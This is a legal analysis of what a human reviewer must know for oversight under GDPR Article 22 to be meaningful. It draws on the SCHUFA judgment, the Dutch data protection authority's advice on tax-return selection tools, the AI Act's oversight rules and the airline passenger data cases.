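# What a human reviewer must know under GDPR Article 22: how the system works or the facts of the case

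## What Article 22 says about human review, and the two readings of it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are made by software without real human involvement. Many organisations stay outside the restriction by having an employee look at the software's output before acting on it. Data protection authorities accept this only if the review is meaningful, and they have not fully worked out what the employee must know for it to count.

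Software flags a tax return as likely to contain an error, and the suspect item is a large deduction for medical costs. A tax official can correct the return, so that the taxpayer owes more, or let it stand. One official might have no idea how the software picks returns, but ask for the receipts and find half of them missing. Another might know the software well, including the kinds of return on which it tends to go wrong, but correct this one after looking only at the flag. In which of these cases did a human make the decision?

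In data protection law, the tax authority is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for compliance. The taxpayer is the data subject. The software is a selection tool, because it picks files for human examination. It also does profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The official is the reviewer, the person who examines a system's output before or after it takes effect.

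### The four paragraphs and recital 71

Article 22(1), as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", which can include profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A corrected tax return easily meets the requirement about effects because it changes what someone owes. The open question in the official's case is whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

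Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on contract or consent must at least offer human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. Paragraph 4 prohibits basing any of these decisions on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, again with safeguards. Paragraph 4 may well apply to a tool that reads medical deductions if no human plays a real part in the decision.

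Recital 71, in the preamble to the GDPR, guides the interpretation of Article 22 but creates no duties of its own. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical case for Article 22, and it lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. A tax authority could therefore in principle decide cases without an official, if parliament passed a suitable law. Recital 71 also includes an explanation of the decision among the safeguards that should apply "in any case", but Article 22 itself does not list this safeguard.

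Lawyers disagree about whether paragraph 1 is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. The Article 29 Working Party, which was the joint advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, treats it as a general prohibition. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, final version adopted February 2018) are the leading guidance. One of its arguments is that the consent exception would otherwise make little sense, because nobody can object and consent to the same processing. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, report that most legal scholars and two Dutch district courts agree, though they note at least one dissenter, Luca Tosoni. If the majority is right, the tax authority has to arrange human review for every taxpayer in advance, whether or not anyone complains.

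### Review before the decision and review on request

Under this scheme, a human can review a decision before or after it takes effect. In the tax example, the official acts before the correction takes effect. If that review is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22(1) does not apply to it. Where an exception allows a solely automated decision, the decision takes effect first, and a human reviews it only if the person affected asks under Article 22(3). Lazcoz and de Hert call the earlier reviewer a human "in the loop" and the later one a human "out of the loop".

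Prior review is part of making the decision, while review on request is a remedy against a decision that software has already lawfully made. A controller therefore cannot repair an unlawful decision by offering a review afterwards. If the decision was solely automated and no exception covered it, it remains unlawful even if a human later reviews it.

Controllers also have a motive to add a prior reviewer who does very little. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that with a human in the loop, the exceptions and safeguards of Article 22 no longer apply, nor do the specific duties to tell people that automated decision-making exists and to give them meaningful information about its logic. The general rules on fair and transparent processing still apply, but the controller avoids enough obligations that it matters a good deal how much the human must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22.

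### Where the rule came from

The idea appeared four decades before the GDPR, in the French data protection act of 1978. The act barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. It also barred public bodies and companies from using such a profile as the sole basis for a decision that involved judging someone's behaviour. The EU adopted this "sole basis" rule in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the direct predecessor of Article 22. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, authorities rarely enforced Article 15 and controllers found it easy to get around.

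The European Commission's reasons for Article 15 are more useful today than the article's record. In 1990 it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions about them, which they would lose if institutions decided solely on the basis of their "data shadow". In 1992 it added the concern that software output looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Psychologists now call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Making sure a person's circumstances are heard can call for a different kind of reviewer than keeping officials from trusting a machine too much.

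Article 22 may change again, because the Commission has proposed loosening it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon the general ban. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text from the Council, where national governments sit, that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Three-way negotiations with the Commission and the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The wording set out above stands until those negotiations result in a new law.

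### The 2018 test

The word "meaningful" comes from the Article 29 Working Party, not from Article 22 itself. The Working Party wrote that a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and gave the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. Such a decision is still solely automated, even if a person signs it. A very low override rate (the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change) may be a sign of this, although a very accurate system could produce the same figure.

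According to the Working Party, oversight counts as human involvement only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person who carries it out must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider "all the relevant data". The Working Party set nearly the same requirements for review on request, but added that the reviewer must also consider any further information the data subject provides.

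An official whose manager has forbidden corrections to the software's result lacks "authority". The meaning of "competence" is less clear. In legal usage it can mean formal power, and the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) uses it that way in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, where a prison officer lacks competence because the officer may not alter a risk prediction or the decision a judge bases on it. But "authority" already covers formal power, and the Working Party wrote "authority and capability" instead in its passage on review on request, so competence probably means ability. That could be ability in a field such as tax law, or ability to judge the output of the particular software. On the second reading, the reviewer has a duty to understand the system.

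"All the relevant data" suggests instead that the reviewer must know the facts of the case. The drafting history supports this reading a little. The Article 29 Working Party's October 2017 draft told reviewers to consider "all the available input and output data", which limited them to what the system had taken in and produced. The final wording also covers relevant data that no system has processed, such as receipts in a taxpayer's drawer. The Working Party's own example of a decision that is not solely automated fits this reading too. In it, a human reviews what is in effect a recommendation from software and "takes account of other factors" before deciding. But "relevant data" could also include information about how the tool works and where it fails.

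The Working Party that wrote the guidelines was an advisory body. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them at its first plenary meeting in 2018, and recital 72 of the GDPR foresees that the Board will issue guidance on profiling. The guidelines are therefore the best evidence of how regulators will act, but they are not law, and Lazcoz and de Hert class them as soft law. Courts may depart from them, though the Amsterdam District Court followed them when it asked, in cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, whether there had been meaningful human intervention. Some scholars infer from a 2014 judgment of Germany's Federal Court on credit reports, under the old Directive, that quite nominal human involvement would be enough to keep a decision outside Article 22. Lazcoz and de Hert reject that inference, and it is hard to reconcile with the later Dutch cases.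 The EU's Court of Justice has the final say, and it held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it decisively.

### Two readings, and a combination

Under what can be called the system reading, a reviewer needs system understanding, meaning knowledge of what data the system uses, broadly how it reaches its output, where it errs and how the output shapes the decision. A reviewer who cannot tell a reliable flag from an unreliable one has no good basis for departing from either and will tend to go along with both, so the authority to change the decision is of little use. This reading also answers the Commission's 1992 worry most directly, since an official who knows that a tool is often wrong about unusual medical costs is less likely to treat its output as incontrovertible. Its weakness is that knowledge about a system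 is general, so the official may know that one flag in five is wrong and still be unable to say whether the flag in a particular case is wrong.

On the case reading, a reviewer needs independent case knowledge, meaning facts about the person's case that the reviewer obtains or checks without relying on the system's output. The argument comes from the word "solely". If the official corrects the return because the receipts are missing, the decision rests on the receipts, and the flag only explains why the official opened the file. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives this reading some support in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document. The AP warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether they need information beyond what the algorithm used. A reviewer would not need to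 understand the algorithm to catch the error in one of the AP's examples, where a human recognises a misplaced comma in an amount that the algorithm took for a sign of fraud.

The case reading also has a gap, because the flag leads the official to expect an error, and people who expect an error may read ambiguous papers as confirming it. An official who does not know how weak the flag is as evidence cannot correct for that.

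Under a combined view, the reviewer needs both kinds of knowledge, and the AEPD comes closest to stating this. Its reviewer must know the system's capabilities and limits, and must also be able to obtain data that the system left out and that the reviewer thinks necessary for the specific case. This fits the 2018 test well, because the Working Party put competence and relevant data in consecutive sentences about the same person. It is also the most demanding position. The AEPD's list of what the reviewer must be able to know includes how the controller collected the input data and even the data implicit in the model, which few tax officials could master for a machine-learning tool. The AP acknowledged in March 2025 that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

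The two readings differ on who qualifies as a reviewer. Under the case reading, an experienced tax official qualifies from the first day, given access to the file and the authority to ask questions. Under the system reading, the same official does not qualify until someone has explained the tool, while a newcomer with good training on it might. The system reading also requires the controller to repeat that training when the tool changes. Under the case reading, reviewers need time to learn the facts of every case independently, which may be more work overall if the tool flags a hundred thousand returns.

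The choice between the readings matters most for opaque models, whose workings even their developers can describe only roughly. The AP considers meaningful intervention generally easy to organise for software that follows fixed rules, but sees a possible problem where a machine-learning system has learned on its own how inputs lead to outputs. A strict system reading could rule out such models for serious decisions unless reviewers need only an outline of their behaviour and known errors. The case reading allows them as long as the official can decide without them. That is easy when the question is whether receipts exist, but much harder when the output is a prediction drawn from thousands of other people's data, because, as the legal scholar Maja Brkan has argued, a human reviewer will struggle to justify a different answer.

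## Finding the decision that needs a human

A human review keeps a decision outside Article 22 only if it comes after the software has produced its output and before that output has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. The controller therefore first has to find the automated step that has such an effect. This can be difficult because one output often has several effects.

Suppose the flag on the tax return also froze the taxpayer's housing allowance until an official finished the check. If the official examined the receipts carefully, the correction would be a human decision, but the freeze would still be automated because it took effect as soon as the software raised the flag. However much the official knew about the software or the taxpayer, the review would come too late to help the taxpayer pay this month's rent.

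### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading authority on which step counts as the decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the company involved. SCHUFA is a private German firm that sells banks and other businesses information about people's creditworthiness. It assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict how likely that person is to, say, repay a loan. This probability is the person's score.

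A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

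On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is already a decision under Article 22(1) if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court divided the article into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and its effects on the person must be serious enough. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was easily met, since everyone agreed that SCHUFA was profiling people and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score is insufficient, and concluded that a score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant.

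The CJEU refused to treat the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision, because the person affected could then be left without an explanation of the score. The bank would have to explain its decision but generally lacks the information to do so, while SCHUFA, which has that information, would have no duty to provide it because it would not be considered to have made a decision.

The CJEU also settled the dispute over whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition, holding that in principle it is. SCHUFA therefore needs an exception under Article 22(2). The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law supplies a valid one. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their production.

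### The employee at the bank

A score counts as a decision only in some settings. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, stressed that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. If a lender gave the score little weight, producing it for that lender would not meet the third condition. This is awkward for SCHUFA, because the lawfulness of its own processing depends partly on what employees of other companies do with the score.

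In the court's reasoning, the bank employee matters under the third condition, because how the bank handles applications determines how much the score affects the applicant. One would expect a human to matter under the word "solely" instead, but the court applied that word to the calculation of the score, in which no bank employee takes part.

A bank employee who sees only the score and refuses every applicant below a threshold does not take the process outside Article 22, because the score still determines the refusal, even though a person signs it. Another employee might look at payslips, rent and existing debts, lend to some people with poor scores and refuse some with good ones. The score then no longer has a determining role, and the bank's own refusal is not solely automated either. This may be enough to take the whole process outside Article 22, but the court did not say how much the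 other grounds must count, or when drawing on a score becomes drawing strongly on it.

The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of reliance. If a bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, its employees may be following the score, or they may be checking incomes themselves and reaching the same answer, because people with low scores often have too little income for the loan. Employees who follow the score and employees who check incomes would decide differently only when the score conflicts with the other evidence. A bank that wants to know which of its steps is the decision should look at what its employees did in those cases.

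The court set no requirement for what the employee must know. It could hardly have required detailed knowledge of the scoring method, because SCHUFA kept the weights secret. It treated the bank's ignorance as a reason to apply Article 22 to SCHUFA, but did not discuss whether that ignorance made the bank's own review inadequate. The judgment is compatible with both readings. It gives some support to the case reading, because a bank apparently reduces its reliance on the score by considering other facts, which its employees can do without knowing the weights. But supporters of the system reading can reply that an employee who does not know the weights cannot tell how much to rely on the score.

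### Is selection for a check a decision?

A tax authority's selection tool differs from a credit score because its output starts an examination instead of settling the outcome, and because the organisation that runs the tool also makes the final decision. In SCHUFA, the CJEU was worried about a gap in protection in a three-party case where the person affected could get an explanation from neither company, whereas a taxpayer has only one authority to ask. But the court's broad concept of a decision is not confined to three-party cases, so these differences do not necessarily make SCHUFA irrelevant to selection tools. The Dutch government took the problem seriously within months.

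On 12 March 2024 the state advocate, the Dutch state's external legal adviser, issued an opinion that cast doubt on whether the automated tools that select tax returns and benefit applications were lawful without new legislation. The opinion led members of the lower house of parliament to request a list of all government algorithms that might be unlawful, according to ministers' answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), a record of the house's questions. The difficulty arises because the Dutch act that implements the GDPR allows public bodies to take solely automated decisions, but not ones based on profiling. If selecting a return is itself a decision with serious effects, and the selection is based on a profile, the tax authority needs a specific law that it does not have.

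The state secretary for taxation put the question to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) in April, and the AP answered in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), dated 10 October. The AP accepted most of the premises that made the tools look unlawful. Many of the tax authority's selection rules involve profiling because they apply a general assumption to an individual, for example that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes in their returns. A rule that selects amounts above a certain level is also profiling if the reason is that large amounts tend to be risky, but not if the reason is that a different statutory rate applies to them, because that involves no prediction. The AP added that a tool that marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the other 99% as low risk.

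The AP also agreed that selecting a return, or not selecting it, is a "decision" under Article 22. It reads the word broadly, to cover any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The seriousness of those consequences limits when Article 22 applies. Selection for a manual check does not change the taxpayer's legal position, and an ordinary check is not a serious burden. A human can therefore still intervene between the decision and its effects, which is where the AP thinks human intervention belongs.

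On this analysis, the tax authority may select returns for a manual check without special legislation, provided that serious effects follow only after meaningful human review and that the selection itself has no other serious effects. Under the AP's further conditions, the tax authority must investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, check for it periodically, and make the selection sufficiently known to the person concerned.

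### Which effects are serious

Most of the practical work is checking the condition about other effects, because a tool can affect people in ways besides sending their file to an official. The AP examined several of these effects.

| Effect of being selected | The AP's assessment |
|---|---|
| Extra questions, time and effort, a later tax assessment | Not serious |
| A greater chance that a real error comes to light | Not serious in itself |
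| A check of the entire return | Not serious, unless it happens again year after year |
| An audit of a self-employed person's books | Not serious |
| A structurally and substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations for certain groups or individuals | Serious above a certain level |
| Automatic storage of the risk label, or sharing it with other bodies | Quickly serious |
| An unannounced home visit that in fact only the computer decides on | Serious, and unlawful without a specific law |

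The AP based some of this on two judgments of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023 about drivers for Uber and Ola. In those cases, automated decisions affected drivers' income, sometimes repeatedly, or involved accusations of conduct that could lead to the loss of their taxi licence. The AP inferred that the test is whether a decision of this kind can seriously affect people, not whether it did in the particular case. The line is sometimes hard to draw. A books audit can take up much of a small trader's year, and the AP gave little reason for treating it as an ordinary burden.

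For the taxpayer with the medical costs, the assessment after a manual check is outside Article 22. The official has to check at least whether the assumption behind the selection holds in this case. The AP adds that the official also has to know how the selection rule works. If the official also corrects an unrelated mistake elsewhere in the return, that correction is based on the facts found during the check, not on the profile.

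When the tool does not select a return, the taxpayer gets an assessment that no human has seen. The AP treated this as two decisions. The decision not to select the return is based on a low-risk profile, so it uses profiling, but it has no serious effect. The assessment that follows has legal effect, but profiling does not influence the amount, which is based on figures from the taxpayer, an employer or a bank. The Dutch exception for public bodies therefore covers the assessment, and general administrative law provides the safeguards that Article 22 requires. The exception would not apply if a tool used the risk profile to estimate someone's income.

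In January 2025, the member of parliament Ergin asked whether the AP was applying the law less strictly than the CJEU. State secretary Struycken denied it in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025). The letter argues chiefly that both bodies treat a decision as automated when it depends mainly on an automated assessment, even if a human formally takes it, and that the AP's requirement of meaningful review follows from this. That seems right as far as it goes. In SCHUFA, the score could not count as mere preparation because refusal almost always followed from it, whereas a flagged return leads to a correction only if an official finds something wrong.

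But this is a claim about what officials do, and the AP said it had not investigated the facts. It relied on the tax authority's description of the process. If officials corrected whatever the tool flagged without asking for receipts, the flag would have the same determining role as the score in SCHUFA, and the AP's permission would no longer apply.

### Çapkurt's criticism

In the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* in April 2025, Fatma Çapkurt criticised the AP's analysis. She argued that the AP's five conditions are hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision is based solely on profiling. She also argued that the AP had overlooked the right to respect for private life. Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the Dutch constitution, the state may interfere with that right only on the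 basis of legislation.

On 1 July 2025, two state secretaries answered questions from Van Nispen, a member of the Tweede Kamer. They conceded that the five conditions do not entirely match Article 22, and explained that the AP had written them for selection that falls outside the prohibition. This explanation is only partly convincing. The conditions on discrimination and on informing people could apply to any selection tool. But the other two, that serious effects occur only after human involvement and that selection itself has no serious effects, are what put a tool outside the prohibition. Çapkurt's objection therefore holds for three of the five conditions. The AP would have been clearer if it had separated the Article 22 test from the general duties of a careful authority.

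The state secretaries accepted the principle behind the privacy objection, that any interference needs a clear, foreseeable and accessible law. They said the legislation that gives a public body its task or duty also provides the basis for processing personal data. But they did not show that a general statutory task makes profiling foreseeable to the person profiled, so the objection still stands. It is separate from the problem of what reviewers must know, because even an official who fully understands the tool and the facts of the case cannot make profiling lawful if the law does not permit it.

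The ministers also agreed that without documentation and transparency it is practically impossible to establish whether a decision was based solely on profiling. But they refused to compile the list of algorithms that members had asked for because, according to the AP's analysis, tools that meet its conditions are not prohibited. They pointed instead to plans to put all high-impact algorithms in a public register. They said that, as far as they knew, government bodies use risk selection only to decide whether to look further. Until the register is complete, people outside the government can do little to check this.

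### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make it easier to leave humans out of decisions in some cases. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the recital on Article 22, which contains two clarifications. One is that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met", which turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The permitted cases might stay much the same, but courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and would have less reason to do so if the law began with a permission.

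The other clarification concerns the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. A lender that could have an employee assess each application may struggle to show that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could also make the decision would not stop the lender from automating it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the lender would have to choose the least intrusive one.

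The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, delivered a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus proposal on 10 February 2026. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), they assessed whether the proposal simplifies compliance, improves legal certainty and protects fundamental rights. The objection White reports from the opinion concerns the definition of personal data, not Article 22. The Supervisor thought the proposal would narrow that definition significantly.

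National governments have since rewritten the text several times, and the compromise draft that EDRi welcomed was only the first. In a draft from May, the Council of the EU (2026) began the recital with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, as the GDPR does now, but apparently kept the clarification about contracts. The governments agreed their position in October, but according to White, negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own. As of December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording.

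The two clarifications affect when a reviewer is needed, not what the reviewer must know. They do not define "solely" or meaningful involvement, and they add nothing about competence or the data a reviewer must consider. Little would change for the tax authority, because it relies on legislation rather than contracts with taxpayers, but a lender could more easily drop the employee who looks at applications before a refusal. As long as paragraph 3 remains in force, a refused applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards, and the dispute about what the human must know would then be about that later review.

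## How much of the system the reviewer must understand

Article 22 does not mention the reviewer's knowledge of the software. The most specific guidance on this from a regulator, and the plainest official statement of the system reading, is the advice the AP gave the Dutch state secretary for taxation in October 2024. According to the AP, the official who handles a selected file must know how the automated process works and understand how it shapes the final decision.

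### Why the official would need to know the reason for a flag

The AP reasoned that human intervention can prevent or change a consequence only if the person intervening can judge whether the selection was right in the particular case. The manual check is supposed to establish whether the assumption behind the selection is true of the taxpayer, so the official needs to know what that assumption is.

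Suppose the tool flags a tax return because the taxpayer has just bought a first home, and first-time buyers often get their mortgage interest wrong. A careful official who sees only the flag may notice a large medical deduction, ask for the receipts, find them in order and close the file without checking the mortgage interest. If a receipt is missing, the official may conclude that the tool works well, although medical costs had nothing to do with the flag.

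Software can select a case for several reasons that differ greatly in value. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter about the tax authority's tools, mention a case that reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in 2023. Software had picked a woman's return because the authority had corrected her return for an earlier year and because her deduction for medical and transport costs was high for her income. An official must know these reasons, not just that the return was flagged, to be able to discount them. The earlier correction is weak evidence about this year's receipts, and the high deduction would fit many people who are chronically ill and poor.

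The AP also had a legal reason. The controller must, if necessary, be able to account for the automated process so that the person selected can contest it in court. This duty falls on the organisation, which could in principle meet it through its lawyers and data scientists without every official knowing the rule. The duty so supports the system reading less directly than the argument about checking the assumption does.

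In its assessment of the income tax process, the AP therefore concluded that a manual check of a selected return is meaningful human intervention unless the official is unfamiliar with the "precise working" of the selection rule or algorithm. An official who asks for the receipts and finds half of them missing would fail this test if they did not know how the tool picks returns. The tax assessment would then count as solely automated, even if every figure in it was right.

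That is hard to reconcile with the AP's view that when an official corrects an unrelated mistake, the correction rests on the facts found during the check. A missing medical receipt is also a fact found during the check. If the official knew nothing about the selection rule in either case, it is not obvious why one correction should rest on facts and the other on the profile. The AP could answer that the flag biases the official about the suspect item. That is plausible, but the problem is then undue influence, which an official might resist without learning the rule.

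In its consultation document of March 2025, the AP argued more modestly that a reviewer without insight into the algorithm "would essentially have to re-evaluate the entire process" when weighing its outcome. The AP meant this as a reason for training reviewers, but it also lends some support to the case reading, because a reviewer who does re-evaluate everything apparently does not need the insight. Understanding the system would then save work when there are many files and little time, but would be unnecessary for an official who is able and willing to decide the case from scratch.

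### From "precise working" to "broad outline"

The AP has since described the required knowledge in milder terms. Its March 2025 draft guidance asks for "at least" a general understanding of how an algorithm arrives at its results. *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the AP published the final version in July, after comments from government agencies, companies, industry associations and academics. The annexes of August 2025, which refer to that final guidance, require an employee to understand at least "in broad outline" (*op hoofdlijnen*) how a selection tool picks a file.

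The second half of the requirement changed as well. In 2024 the official had to understand how the automated process shapes the final decision. In August 2025 the AP wrote that the employee must understand how his own assessment shapes it. An official could satisfy the later version by knowing that nothing happens to the taxpayer until he signs off. The earlier version also requires some idea of how far the flag has already determined the decision.

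Whether this is a retreat depends on the tool. The precise working of a rule such as "select if medical costs exceed a set share of income" fits in one sentence, so an official who knows it in outline knows nearly all of it. According to the AP, only a small number of the tax authority's tools used machine learning to set the selection criteria or their weights. For the rest, "broad outline" mostly clarifies what the AP could reasonably have meant in 2024, though some tools have more than a hundred rules, which anyone would struggle to remember.

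For machine-learning models, the new wording is a real relaxation, because knowing broadly how a model works is very different from knowing precisely how it works. An official can learn that a model gives a lot of weight to medical costs, income and past corrections, but hardly anyone can say precisely how it combines them.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) did not present this as a change of position. In its covering letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it urgently asked the tax authority to test whether its tools comply in practice with the 2024 advice, which still contains the words "precise working". A cautious controller could therefore hold officials to the stricter standard. The later document is a better guide to what the AP will look for, because it addresses what employees must be able to do and the AP wrote it after receiving the tax authority's answers about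 its tools. But the words "in any case" make the outline a minimum, and some decisions may require more.

### Five levels

"Knowing how the system works" covers several kinds of knowledge, and separating them narrows much of the disagreement. A reviewer may know what data the system uses and where the data come from. The reviewer may also know the system's rules or, for a learned model, the factors that count most. Knowledge of errors and limits is separate, because an official can know every factor in a model without knowing that it does badly on returns from people who moved abroad during the year. The reviewer may also know what role the output plays in the decision, for example that a flag starts a check but doesn't prove anything. The last kind is knowledge of the internal workings, which in a neural network are a great many numerical weights with no individual meaning to a human reader.

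The AP's draft covers the first four in its questions for organisations. The AP asks whether reviewers know what data and factors the algorithm uses, have access to those data, and have a basic knowledge of statistics. It suggests testing what reviewers have learned in training by asking them how the output changes if certain variables change, how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and which groups it may flag more often. The document is not a checklist, and the AP says some questions will not apply to every process. But the draft cites an Austrian administrative court ruling that controllers must train and instruct reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically, which suggests that at least some training is a legal duty.

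The AP took part of its training list from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection lists automation bias and lack of interpretability as reasons why a decision that a human formally takes may really be solely automated. The ICO worries that reviewers who cannot interpret a complex system's output will start to agree with it without using their own judgement. It describes interpretability as the reviewer's ability to predict how the output would change with different inputs, identify the inputs that mattered most for a particular output, and recognise when the output might be wrong. The reviewer doesn't need to read the model's code to do any of this. The guidance has no authority in the EU, and the UK parliament replaced the British version of Article 22 in 2025, but its description of interpretability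 is probably the most usable definition of system understanding that a regulator has produced.

The Spanish authority, the AEPD, requires the reviewer to know the most about the system. The reviewer must know the system's capabilities and limits, how the controller collected the input data, and the data implicit in the model, which comes close to knowing its internal workings.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) puts more of the burden on the system's design. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that systems give a confidence score and a clear rationale with their output, so that the human operator can judge how reliable the output is and whether the logic is sound. It also warns that an operator's awareness of the system's limits is not enough, and that systems need safeguards to stop them from working outside their intended function. The EDPS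 says that the document offers no legal interpretation, so it is evidence of good design and not of what Article 22 requires.

The main weakness of the system reading is that an official can know how a tool works in general and still not know whether a particular flag is wrong. A score and a rationale for each output would help, because the official could see from the rationale what to check. The rationale is knowledge about the system, but it concerns only the case at hand, and an official could use it on the first day in the job. Such explanations are useful only if they are accurate, and experiments on whether they improve people's decisions have given mixed results.

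### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems by the level of risk they pose, is the only binding text that describes what an overseer must be able to understand. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to supply it in a way that lets its overseers properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

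Article 14 is therefore mainly about errors, limits and the meaning of the output. It refers to interpretation tools but does not require anyone to understand the model's internal workings. This weighs against the strictest version of the system reading, because the legislature wrote Article 14 with opaque machine-learning models in mind and still required only an understanding of the system's capacities and limitations.

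Neither article applies yet. High-risk systems were due to come under these rules on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. This regulation, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, is separate from the pending proposal to amend the GDPR. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The rules were delayed partly because companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would turn these requirements into working methods.

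Even then the Act will not cover every system. Annex III lists credit scoring and decisions on eligibility for public benefits, but not the selection of tax returns, and software that only applies rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. Compliance with the Act also does not settle the Article 22 question. A bank might train its staff as Article 26 requires and still have them approve every score in five seconds. The AP treats Article 14 as a source of clarification for the GDPR, which seems appropriate.

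| What the reviewer knows | In the tax example | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The tool reads the return and data from the employer | AP (March 2025), AEPD |
| Rules or main factors | High medical costs for the income lead to a flag | AP (2024), AP (August 2025, in outline), ICO, EDPS |
| Known errors and limits | The tool often flags chronically ill people without cause | AP (March 2025), AEPD, ICO, AI Act, EDPS |
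| The output's role in the decision | A flag opens a check and proves nothing | AP (2024), AI Act in part |
| Internal workings | The exact weights in a learned model | AEPD in part, AP (2024) if "precise working" means this |

### The air passenger cases

The Court of Justice has said more about how much of the system a reviewer must understand in two cases on airline passenger data than in its Article 22 decisions. Airlines send government units booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), which include itineraries, payment details and baggage information. The units automatically check these records against databases and risk criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals.

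Opinion 1/15 (2017) concerned a draft agreement on sending passenger data to Canada. The court reasoned in paragraph 173 that automated analysis always has some margin of error, so any positive result needs an "individual re-examination by non-automated means" before the authorities take a measure that harms the passenger. The opinion requires this human check but does not describe what the reviewer must know.

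The court said more in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), about the EU's own PNR Directive. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers had found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated processing were wrong matches. It therefore required member states to give reviewers objective criteria for verifying whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. A reviewer can often verify a match from facts about the passenger, for example by comparing the date of birth of someone who shares a suspect's name, but checking for discrimination requires knowing the criteria the automated processing uses. So the court wanted reviewers to know both the facts of the case and something of how the system works, though it did not put it in those terms.

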